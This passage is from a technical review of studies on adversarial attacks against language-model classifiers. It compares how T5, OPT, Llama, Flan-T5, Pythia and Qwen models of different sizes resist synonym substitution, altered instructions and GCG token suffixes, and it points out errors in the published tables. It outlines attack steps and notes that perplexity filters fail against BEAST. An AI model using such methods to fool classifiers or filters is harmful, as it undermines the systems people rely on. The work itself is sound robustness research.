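T5-11b and OPT-13b have the same clean accuracy on SST-2, 0.9656, but their attack success rates are 0.767 and 0.185. The attack probably covered the full validation set of 872 sentences, since both models' figures correspond to whole numbers of sentences. If so, each model classified 842 sentences correctly before the attack, while afterwards T5-11b classified 196 correctly and OPT-13b 686. The margin of error on each success rate is then about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

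Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models resist synonym substitution better than encoder-decoder models. Their results for the largest model in each family support this on only three of the five datasets.

| Dataset | ASR, T5-11b | ASR, OPT-13b | ASR, Llama-13b | Words changed, T5-11b | Words changed, OPT-13b | Words changed, Llama-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.660* | 0.150 | 0.130 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 8.8% |
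| SST-2 | 0.767 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 20.4% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| MRPC | 0.920 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 8.7% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| AG News | 0.153* | 0.181 | 0.177 | 18.7% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| DBpedia | 0.111 | 0.202 | 0.266 | 17.2% | 5.8% | 9.1% |

On AG News and DBpedia, T5-11b had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the three models, and the attack changed about two to three times as many words in its inputs as it did for the other two. Even the smaller T5-3b had a lower ASR on DBpedia (0.132) than every OPT and Llama model. These results count against the paper's claim that an encoder-decoder design makes a model fragile. Small T5 models were more vulnerable than small OPT models on every dataset, but that supports only a narrower claim about small models.

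The families also differ in how they were trained. T5 learned mainly by filling in gaps in web text, whereas OPT and Llama learned to predict the next token, and all three had different training data. Fine-tuning may also have suited one family better than another. No two models in the study differ only in architecture, so the study cannot isolate the effect of architecture. A better test would train an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model on the same data, fine-tune both in the same way, and attack them with several methods.

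Decoder-only models do not seem to be more robust in general. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) attacked the encoder-only models BERT and RoBERTa and the decoder-only model GPT-2. They used TextFooler and A2T, which ranks words by their gradients and replaces them with synonyms. Averaged over both attacks and three tasks, the success rate for each kind of model was between 0.40 and 0.50. The study did not include an encoder-decoder model, so it covers only half of the comparison.

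Another possibility is that the attack works badly on OPT and Llama, and the replacement rates give some reason to suspect this. On IMDB, the attack changed 14.1% of the words for T5-3b but only 6.7% for OPT-13b, and it failed on 85% of the reviews that OPT-13b had classified correctly. Yang and colleagues define the replacement rate as how much of the text must be altered to change the prediction, which suggests an average over successful attacks. In that case, the attack either fooled OPT-13b after relatively few replacements or failed, even though the T5-3b results show that it could make many more.

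If the average also includes failed attacks, those attacks must have stopped much earlier on OPT. If they had all changed 14% of the words, the average for OPT-13b would have been at least 12%. The low rate could mean that the search ran out of useful replacements, perhaps because of gradient masking. It could also mean that OPT-13b really is fragile on a few reviews and robust on the rest.

A very different attack succeeded far more often on a Llama model of similar size. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (*LBA*, 2026) attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, seeing only its labels. Their method swaps random words for synonyms until the label changes, then searches for a less altered text that still changes the label. With at most 50 queries per text, it succeeded on 89.6% of single sentences from film reviews and changed 14.9% of the words. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues,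 Llama-7b had an ASR of 15.3% on SST-2, whose sentences also come from film reviews, with 9.2% of the words changed.

That comparison is loose because the Llama 2 model apparently had no fine-tuning for the task, and random synonyms can easily change a sentence's sentiment. Still, a decoder-only design does not protect a 7-billion-parameter model from synonym attacks in general. Fine-tuning T5-11b and OPT-13b on SST-2 and running the same black-box attack on both would take fairly little compute and show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. If TextFooler fooled OPT-13b nearly as easily as T5-11b, the original gap would mostly reflect how well the gradient attack suits each model family.

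### Errors in the published results

All 65 published success rates can be checked against the identity that links the ASR to the two accuracies. The 40 rates for OPT and Llama match it to within 0.0001. About half of the 25 rates for T5 are off by up to 0.008, possibly because they were calculated separately or from a slightly different set of texts. These differences are too small to affect the trends.

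The exception is the mismatch noted earlier for T5-11b on AG News (0.153 reported, 0.081 implied). The trend holds with either value, because both are below T5-3b's 0.210. T5-11b also remains below OPT-13b and Llama-13b on this dataset.

A more important error is in the main IMDB results, where the row for T5-11b is identical, to four decimal places, to the row for Flan-T5-11b in a later table comparing the two families. That later table gives T5-11b a clean accuracy of 0.935 and an ASR of 0.475 instead of 0.660. The version that Yang and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop has the same figures for T5-11b in its main IMDB results.

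Either of two mistakes could have produced this. Someone may have copied the Flan-T5 row into the main results, in which case T5's ASR on IMDB falls steadily from 220 million parameters upwards, reaching 0.475. Or someone may have swapped the two labels in the later table, in which case T5's ASR stops falling at 3 billion parameters. A copied row seems more likely, since the standard T5 also had the lower ASR at three of the four smaller sizes. Only the original data could settle this, and without it IMDB is weak evidence for either steady improvement or a plateau.

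The text of the paper also contradicts its tables in places:

- It describes T5's ASR on SST-2 as reaching its minimum at 770 million parameters. The table shows a maximum there, and so does an earlier sentence in the same discussion. The lowest value at that size is the accuracy under attack.
- It reports a consistent decrease in OPT's ASR on SST-2 shortly after pointing out the increase at 13 billion parameters.
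- In discussing AG News and DBpedia, it reports a marked decline in ASR around 770 million or 1 billion parameters for both T5 and OPT. T5's ASR on DBpedia did fall sharply there, from 0.58 to 0.25. But between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, OPT's ASR rose slightly on AG News and fell only from 0.294 to 0.280 on DBpedia.

None of the tables gives confidence intervals, and each cell appears to come from one fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues did train four versions of T5-770m on IMDB, which differed in numerical precision or in the use of LoRA, and these give a rough idea of the variation. Their ASRs ranged from 0.813 to 0.835, so a gap of 0.02 between two sizes means little. Variation may well be larger on MRPC, which has far fewer training examples.

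T5's improvement on AG News and DBpedia is far larger than this variation and continues across all five sizes, so it is hard to dismiss. It is also fairly clear that T5 does not improve on SST-2 between its smallest and largest sizes, because the difference between 0.73 and 0.77 is within the sampling error for 872 sentences, and an improvement as large as the one on AG News would have been obvious. OPT's reversal at 13 billion parameters is too large to be sampling error alone, but it depends on one trained model, as does the exact size at which T5 peaks on SST-2. On MRPC, the gap between 0.78 and 0.92 is probably real for those two trained models, though fine-tuning again might move the low point to a different size.

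### Studies of newer models

T5 dates from 2019, OPT from 2022 and the first Llama models from 2023. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated a gradient-guided synonym attack on newer model families at several sizes. A few studies are similar, but none shows robustness increasing steadily with size.

Turbal and colleagues tested A2T, a gradient-guided attack, on models of several sizes, most of them older. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples to detect gender bias, political bias or hate speech. Averaged over the three tasks, A2T succeeded on 30% of texts for the smallest GPT-2 and 36% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, although accuracy on unaltered text rose from 74% to 78%. They trained the largest GPT-2 with LoRA and the others without it, so size is not the only difference. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa weren't clearly more robust either.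 A2T's success rate rose from 35% to 37% on BERT and fell from 29% to 28% on RoBERTa. Turbal and colleagues write that the success rate against BERT, averaged over A2T and a second attack, falls with size, but their table shows a rise on all three tasks.

For newer model families, the closest study is *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, in which Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used the BAE attack to alter 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The attack chooses replacements using the target model's probabilities for the four answers, rather than gradients. The targets included Llama 3.2 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters.

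Both models lost 17 percentage points of accuracy when the attack targeted them. The smaller model fell from 59% to 42% and the larger from 69% to 52%. Dividing the loss by clean accuracy gives an ASR of about 0.29 for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger. With so few questions, each rate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. BAE's replacements also fared worst with human judges in the study by Hauser and colleagues, and changing a word in an exam question can change which answer is right.

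Dubrovsky and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive, because the largest model in a family often lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. But they chose word replacements that fooled the largest model, then tested the smaller models on the same altered questions. The target of an attack will usually lose the most accuracy, whatever its size. It would be fairer to compare runs in which each model was itself the target, but those exist only for the two Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen2 family, the smaller model was never the target, and the larger model's loss is 22 points in one table but 5 in another. The 5-point loss matches a run in which a Llama model was the target, so it probably ended up in the wrong table.

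Larger models were not consistently more robust on a different task either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. An attack that inserts sentences into the text succeeded more often as the models grew, but inserting a sentence is a much bigger change than replacing a word with a synonym.

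Other recent studies do not compare model sizes. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) runs TextFooler and BERT-Attack only on the base versions of Flan-T5, BERT and RoBERTa. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports success on about 69% of texts against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when the attacker may try five altered versions of each text, but OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count.

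## Do instruction tuning and other training choices change attack success?

Yang and colleagues also compared several ways of training a model, all on IMDB film reviews. Their main comparison was between T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5. They fine-tuned both models at five sizes and ran the same gradient-based attack on each.

| Size | Clean accuracy, T5 | Clean accuracy, Flan-T5 | ASR, T5 | ASR, Flan-T5 | Words changed, T5 | Words changed, Flan-T5 |
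|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60m | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.897 | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| 220m | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.946 | 0.886 | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| 770m | 0.905 | 0.914 | 0.831 | 0.873 | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 3b | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.644 | 0.749 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 11b | 0.935 | 0.912 | 0.475 | 0.660 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often against Flan-T5 than against the standard T5 at four of the five sizes, and the gap in attack success rate (ASR) grew from 0.04 at 770 million parameters to 0.19 at 11 billion. The exception is the 220-million-parameter pair, where the standard T5's fine-tuning probably went badly. Flan-T5's own ASR fell with each increase in size.

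The gap at 11 billion parameters is the least certain because of the duplicated T5-11b row discussed earlier. If the duplication came from swapped labels in this table, Flan-T5-11b had the lower ASR, and Flan-T5 was easier to fool at only three sizes. Clean accuracy is weak evidence of a swap, since correcting the labels would make Flan-T5's accuracy rise with each increase in size instead of dropping at the largest.

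The best remaining evidence is the 3-billion-parameter pair, which has a gap of 0.11. The gap at 770 million parameters is smaller but probably not just noise, because all four versions of T5-770m that Yang and colleagues trained with different settings had lower ASRs than Flan-T5. They report only one Flan-T5 model per size, so we don't know how much its ASR varies.

### Does familiarity with similar data explain the gap?

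Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 was easier to attack because its instruction tuning included datasets similar to IMDB. They argue that this may have given the model a deeper understanding of the task, making it easier for the attack to find words that were both influential and replaceable.

One problem is that the standard T5 had also seen many film reviews, since both models were fine-tuned on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews before being attacked. Flan-T5's earlier practice would therefore have to have an effect beyond that of fine-tuning. That practice made little difference to clean accuracy, which was less than one percentage point higher for Flan-T5 at 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

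The explanation also fits poorly with another one in the same paper. Yang and colleagues say that ASR falls as T5 models get larger because larger models understand language more deeply, which keeps their answers stable. Deeper understanding might help the model in one case and the attacker in the other, but they don't explain what determines which one it helps.

If influential words were easier to find in Flan-T5, the attack should need fewer replacements. At 3 billion parameters, it changed about 35 words in an average review instead of 39. At 11 billion, where the gap in ASR was largest, it changed the same share of words in both models.

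T5 and Flan-T5 may also differ in more than instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues label the two smallest Flan-T5 models 60m and 220m, like their T5 counterparts, but the published versions have about 80 and 250 million parameters. Further training does not add parameters, so Google must have started from a somewhat different network than the original T5.

Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show whether the gap exceeds normal variation between training runs. To test the role of familiar data, researchers could attack both models on a task unlike any of the 1,836 in Flan-T5's instruction tuning. If Flan-T5 were still easier to fool, familiarity with the task could not be the main reason.

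Testing each model on the texts altered to fool the other would help show whether attacks succeed more often on Flan-T5 because its gradients pick better words to replace or because the model is more fragile. Researchers could replace the same number of words for each model, then run Flan-T5's altered texts on T5 and T5's on Flan-T5. If Flan-T5's gradients pick words that matter in general, its texts should often fool T5. If Flan-T5 is just more fragile, T5's texts should often fool it, but its own texts should rarely fool T5.

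### A study in which Flan-T5 was never fooled

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* seems to contradict these results. Its abstract reports a 0% attack success rate against Flan-T5 and calls the model remarkably resilient to TextFooler and BERT-Attack. However, its tables include only TextFooler results for Flan-T5, and the 0% figure appears to be based on seven texts.

The paper doesn't give the sample size for Flan-T5, but its other figures imply 20 inputs. Flan-T5's clean accuracy was 35%, or seven correct answers out of 20, and TextFooler used an average of 167.57 queries per attack, which equals 1,173 queries divided by seven attacks. The run against RoBERTa, which the paper describes in more detail, also had 20 inputs, and the attack skipped 13 of them because the model had already got them wrong.

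Seven failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. But the small sample can't fully explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues' results. If the true rate were 66%, their lowest figure for Flan-T5 on IMDB, the chance of seven failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,900.

The clean accuracy suggests a problem with the setup. The paper used SST-2 and SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, and its tables don't specify which one the Flan-T5 result comes from. SST-2 is more likely, because the average input had 8.7 words, the same as in a BERT run on SST-2. Guessing between SST-2's two labels would give about 50%. Other researchers tested a larger Flan-T5 without any fine-tuning for the task and measured about 95% on SST-2 and a score of 87 out of 100 on SQuAD v2.

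BERT's results have the same problem. Its clean accuracy was 48% on 100 SST-2 inputs, about what guessing would give, whereas a properly fine-tuned BERT scores above 90%. TextFooler then made BERT misclassify 45 of the 48 inputs it had gotten right. For RoBERTa, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 35% in one table and 20% in another.

The paper describes no fine-tuning on the task, so its classifiers may have had untrained classification heads, which could produce attack success rates as extreme as 0% and 94%. If a model gives the same answer to every input, it gets about half of them right on a balanced two-class task, and no synonym can change its answer. Accuracy is also about half when a model's scores for the two classes are nearly equal, but then almost any replacement can flip the answer. Either success rate is weak evidence about robustness if the model could not do the task before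 the attack.

### Changing the instruction instead of the text

The attack on Flan-T5 changed the review, while *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changed the instruction and left the texts unchanged. An earlier version of *PromptRobust* was titled *PromptBench*, which is now the name of the testing library that *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* used.

Their attacker searches for one altered instruction that raises the model's total loss over a dataset, then uses it with every text. They adapted seven black-box attacks to do this search, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. In one instruction for mathematics problems, TextFooler replaced "calculate the answer" with "calculate the address".

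They measure damage with the performance drop rate:

1 − (score with the altered instruction / score with the original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the drop rate is 0.20. For classification, the same formula gives the ASR from the two accuracies. But an altered instruction can also correct some wrong answers, so the drop rate can be negative.

These are the average drop rates over up to 13 datasets, which range from sentiment analysis to translation and mathematics.

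| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | All seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Flan-T5-large is by far the smallest of the models with a known size, yet it lost less performance than ChatGPT and much less than the two 13-billion-parameter models. Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model with similar instruction tuning, lost even less. *PromptBench* (2023), the library's paper, names ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the most robust models based on partial results, but both Flan models beat ChatGPT in the table above.

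Some of these differences come from how accurate the models were before the attack. Vicuna classified only 21% of SST-2 sentences correctly with unaltered instructions, presumably because it often answered with something other than a label. Flan-T5-large and Llama 2 chat can be compared more fairly, since they started at 95% and 90% on SST-2. Averaged over all seven attacks, Flan-T5-large lost 4% of that accuracy and Llama 2 chat lost 24%.

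GPT-4's low drop rates are not comparable with the others. Running the search on GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with instructions altered to fool ChatGPT. When they tested Flan-T5-large with such instructions, its drop rates were 0.04 for TextFooler and 0.05 for BERT-Attack, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for GPT-4, so Flan-T5-large was more robust on roughly equal terms.

Changes in meaning explain little of the damage, judging by a sample of altered instructions that five people checked. They accepted about 85% or more of them. Excluding the rest lowered the average drop rate from 0.31 to 0.29 for TextFooler and from 0.33 to 0.31 for BERT-Attack.

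Flan-T5's resistance to altered instructions is compatible with its weakness against altered reviews. Instruction tuning trains a model on many differently worded instructions, which may make their exact wording matter less, but it doesn't necessarily train the model on reworded reviews. Instructions are also harder to attack because they usually have a few dozen words at most, and one altered version has to mislead the model on every text, while an attack on a review can tailor its replacements to that review.

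In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after its chat training and found that the chat version held up better against altered instructions. They also compared chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest was usually the most accurate with unaltered instructions, but smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones under attack.

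Changing both the instruction and the text can reduce accuracy far more than changing either alone. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, a set of texts that other researchers had altered to fool language models. On its sentiment task, GPT-4's accuracy was 63.5% with the original instructions, compared with 96.1% on ordinary SST-2 sentences. With instructions altered by TextFooler, it fell to 2.0%. This is far below chance, so GPT-4 probably stopped giving valid labels rather than misread nearly every sentence. One altered SST-2 instruction, which the human judges rejected, told the model to "pause between" the two labels rather than choose one.

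More recent papers also study changes to both the instruction and the text being classified. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) divides an instruction into parts, such as the role assigned to the model, and alters one part at a time. One test replaces 10% of the words with WordNet synonyms, turning "a sentiment classification agent" into "a sentiment analysis agent". *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which a small synonym change to a sentence about an airline's response to delays flips a large language model's sentiment label. The paper proposes a method for certifying robustness, which means guaranteeing that an answer stays the same for every substitution in a defined set.

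No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same synonym attack on a newer model before and after instruction tuning, so the comparison of T5 and Flan-T5 on IMDB remains the most direct evidence.

### Adding a classification head

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the way a model gives its answer affects attack success. They fine-tuned OPT on IMDB once to write the label as a word and once with a classification head.

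| Size | Clean accuracy, word | Clean accuracy, head | ASR, word | ASR, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125m | 0.862 | 0.907 | 0.230 | 0.315 |
| 350m | 0.856 | 0.915 | 0.192 | 0.274 |
| 1.3b | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| 2.7b | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.168 | 0.178 |
| 6.7b | 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.164 | 0.176 |
| 13b | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.150 | 0.164 |

The head raised the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 0.08 in the two smallest models, but changed it by no more than 0.015 in models with 1.3 billion or more parameters.

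Part of the gap in the small models may come from their different clean accuracies. With a head, OPT-125m correctly classified an extra 4.6% of all reviews before the attack. These were probably difficult reviews that it classified with low confidence, so an attack could easily change its answers. But even if the attack changed all of these answers, they would account for only about half of the additional errors. The model with a head was also less accurate after the attack, at 62.2% compared with 66.4%.

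The gap almost disappears in large models, but it should appear there too if it arose because DeepFool works better with a head, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found a similar weakness using attacks that do not rely on gradients or DeepFool, so at least some of the weakness probably comes from the model rather than the attack.

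One study fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, either with a new classification head or by having them fill in a word. In the second method, the model might complete "This movie is" after a review, with "great" counting as positive. Accuracy under attack was about 8 percentage points higher on average with this method than with a new head, and accuracy on unaltered text was nearly the same.

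Raman and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time to find out why. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Each figure averages three training runs.

| How the model gives its answer | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard new head | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Head without its extra layer | 37.4% | 46.7% |
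| Head without the extra layer, trained before the rest of the network | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Word, one phrasing | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Word, average over four phrasings | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| Word, with unrelated names as labels | 42.1% | 50.3% |

The extra layer's 589,824 weights (768 × 768) start out random. Fine-tuning them together with the rest of the network may distort what the network learned earlier, which would explain why removing the layer helped. A model trained to answer with the arbitrary label words "jack" or "john" was almost as robust as one trained to answer with meaningful words.

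The benefit of answering with a word depended on pretraining. When Raman and colleagues started from a RoBERTa with random weights, accuracy under attack on BoolQ was 11.7% when the model answered with a word and 14.8% when it used a classification head. They conclude that filling in a word works better in a pretrained model because it resembles the pretraining task. Averaging over several phrasings also accounts for about half of the improvement on BoolQ, so the benefit would be smaller with a single phrasing.

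Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that a new head makes models with fewer than a billion parameters easier to attack. The evidence that it has almost no effect on larger models comes only from OPT models on IMDB, and neither study explains why the effect nearly disappears.

### LoRA and lower precision

LoRA saves memory by training a pair of small matrices for each layer instead of the layer's own weights. For a layer with 768 × 768 weights, a pair with an inner dimension of 8 has 12,288 numbers to train, about 2% as many. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the values. The weights of a 770-million-parameter model take up about 1.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 0.4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

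Neither made much difference to the attack on IMDB.

| Model | ASR without LoRA | ASR with LoRA | ASR, 16-bit | ASR, 8-bit | ASR, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-770m | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.813 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.185 | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| OPT-2.7b | 0.165 | 0.168 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

LoRA changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 0.004 in all three models. Precision changed it by at most 0.02. For T5, the ASR didn't consistently rise or fall with precision, and the 8-bit version had the highest ASR. Clean accuracy varied by at most about one or two percentage points.

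This matters for the results on model size because Yang and colleagues used LoRA and 8-bit weights as their standard setup. Rounding the weights could distort the gradients and make a model look more robust than it is, but there is no sign of this, since ASRs were similar at 16 bits. They did not repeat the test on their largest models, so the effect could be larger at 11 or 13 billion parameters.

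Turbal and colleagues trained their largest GPT-2 with LoRA and the smaller ones without it. If LoRA has as little effect on GPT-2 as on OPT, it probably does not explain why the gradient-guided attack succeeded more often against the largest model.

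## What do other attacks and larger compute budgets show?

A synonym attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the attacker ran out of permitted words, and the success rate alone can't be used to tell which. Two studies compare model sizes using attacks that can choose any token in the vocabulary, so running out of words hardly explains their failures. *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026) compares tokens chosen using the gradient with random tokens in the same places. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) adds ten tokens to a text without changing any of its words, and also varies how much computing power the attacker and the defender use.

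### Gradient-guided tokens against random ones

*How Perturbations Propagate* tests four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion) on 300 Wikipedia passages of at least 128 tokens. The models predict each token from the ones before it instead of classifying the passages, and the study measures the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the same loss as for T5's label tokens, but averaged over every token in the passage. The smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92 on the unaltered passages, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the actual next token.

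The attacker picks 5% or 30% of the positions at random, which is 6 or 38 tokens in a 128-token passage. At each position, the attacker tests the gradient's shortlist of 50 tokens, as described earlier, and inserts the one that raises the NLL most, if any does. A comparison version has a random token at every position the attack changed, so the two versions differ only in the choice of replacement tokens.

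| Model | NLL at 5%, attack | NLL at 5%, random | Gap | NLL at 30%, attack | NLL at 30%, random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 11.03 | 8.52 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 0.53 | 9.87 | 8.41 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 10.68 | 8.35 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 0.60 | 10.34 | 8.29 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 0.59 | 10.09 | 8.87 | 1.22 |
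| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.56 | 9.80 | 8.61 | 1.19 |

With 5% of the tokens attacked, the gap doesn't shrink as GPT-2 grows. A gap of 0.57 means that the attack makes the typical probability of the next token 43% lower than random tokens do. Each gap's margin of error is at most about 0.1, so most of the variation between sizes could be chance. With 30% attacked, the gap varies more but still doesn't decline steadily, and the second-smallest GPT-2 has the smallest gap in its family. Larger models mostly have lower NLLs under attack, but they also predict ordinary text better. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split text into different tokens, so their NLLs are not directly comparable.

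The researchers also varied the length of the shortlist for the smallest GPT-2, with 30% of the tokens attacked. The NLL rose from 8.91 with one candidate per position to 11.65 with 100. Each extra candidate added an average of 0.22 between one and five candidates, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

With one candidate, the attacker relies almost entirely on the gradient and reaches 8.91, only 0.39 above the 8.52 for random tokens. The gap grows to 2.51 with 50 candidates, so most of the attack's advantage seems to come from running the model on many candidates and keeping the most damaging one, which the random version never does. The comparison is rough because an attacker with one candidate probably made fewer replacements. Testing 50 random tokens at each position in the same way would show how much the gradient contributes.

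The metric may partly explain why the gradient alone has so little effect. The NLL also includes how improbable each replacement is as the next token, so any nonsense word raises it. The gradient at a position only covers how that token affects later predictions, so it misses this part of the increase. Classification doesn't have this problem because the loss depends only on the label.

The attack doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text, which is its biggest difference from a synonym attack. The same study replaced 5% of the words with random WordNet synonyms, which raised the smallest GPT-2's NLL by 0.30, compared with 0.89 for random tokens and 1.46 for the attack. An attacker limited to synonyms would therefore have much weaker replacements to choose from. We also can't tell from a higher NLL whether a classifier would change its answer. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters,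 so the study doesn't cover the sizes at which the results of Yang and colleagues for SST-2 and MRPC are most surprising.

### Adding ten tokens to the end of a text

Howe and colleagues study classifiers over a much wider range of sizes. They mainly use the ten Pythia models, which are decoder-only and have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters once a classification head replaces the output layer. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. The study also includes Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers for three passes over 20,000 examples, with at least three random seeds for each size.

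There are six classification tasks. The accuracies are the lowest among the seeds.

| Task | What the model must decide | Clean accuracy, Pythia 7.6M | Clean accuracy, Pythia 11.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
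| Helpful | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The main attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which builds on HotFlip's first-order estimate:

1. The attacker adds ten arbitrary tokens to the end of the text.
2. One backward pass gives the gradient at each of the ten positions. From these gradients, the attacker lists the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 2,560 in total.
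3. The attacker draws 128 of these replacements at random and runs the model on each resulting text.
4. The replacement that does the most damage goes into the text, and the next iteration starts with a new gradient.

Howe and colleagues ran ten iterations on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch, which took 1,280 test runs per text. They ran two iterations on the other three tasks because more would have pushed the success rates too close to 100%. So the rates can be compared between models on the same task, but not between tasks.

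Unlike a synonym attack, GCG keeps every original word, so it avoids most of the problems with changed meaning. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the added tokens cannot change the right answer, because the model is instructed to ignore them. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand to make sure the labels were still correct. However, the additions are usually gibberish that a reader would notice immediately. In one example, an automated message about a failed download ends with words including "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological". These words would suit an advertisement for pills, so the attack partly uses associations that make sense for a spam filter, but a reader would still recognise the message as a work email.

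Howe and colleagues found that a filter that rejects improbable text would work poorly against BEAST, a black-box attack that adds 25 tokens drawn from a small language model. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. BEAST raised the average perplexity in only 9 of 21 texts, and the highest perplexity within the text in only 2. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary emails and conversations that any cut-off would have either blocked many of them or let many attacks through. They did not test the filter against GCG, whose additions are less fluent and probably easier to filter.

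### Larger models without adversarial training

On IMDB, larger Pythia models were much harder to attack. GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews for the smallest model and on less than 20% for the largest. Larger T5 models were also harder to attack on IMDB, but the difference was smaller.

Model size had different effects on other tasks. On Spam, attacks succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were more accurate before the attack but no more robust to it. Qwen2.5 became somewhat more robust with size on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Size also had an uneven effect under BEAST and a simple attack with random tokens, so the unevenness doesn't depend on GCG's use of gradients.

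The differences between sizes were smaller for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues point out that the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. They also suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set contributes, since larger models generated much of it. If so, small Qwen2.5 models may have gained some of the robustness of the larger ones, but the study doesn't test this.

A July 2024 version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, looked for the source of the unevenness. The researchers fine-tuned the same Pythia model from several checkpoints saved during the last tenth of its pretraining. They also varied the random seed that sets the classification head's starting weights. Both changes affected the attack success rate, but the choice of checkpoint had a larger effect. The resulting variation was at least as large as the effect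 of a tenfold increase in model size.

In any study with one trained model per size, including the one by Yang and colleagues, variation between training runs could look like an effect of size. A second T5-11b trained from scratch might differ from the first in attack success rate on SST-2 as much as T5-770m does. Repeating only the fine-tuning would probably underestimate this variation, because every run would start from the same pretrained weights.

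In a separate test on chat models that had already had safety training, resistance to harmful requests did rise steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this rise to the safety training.

### What the attacker gains from more compute

Attack success depended far more regularly on the attacker's compute than on the size of the model. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line:

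log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

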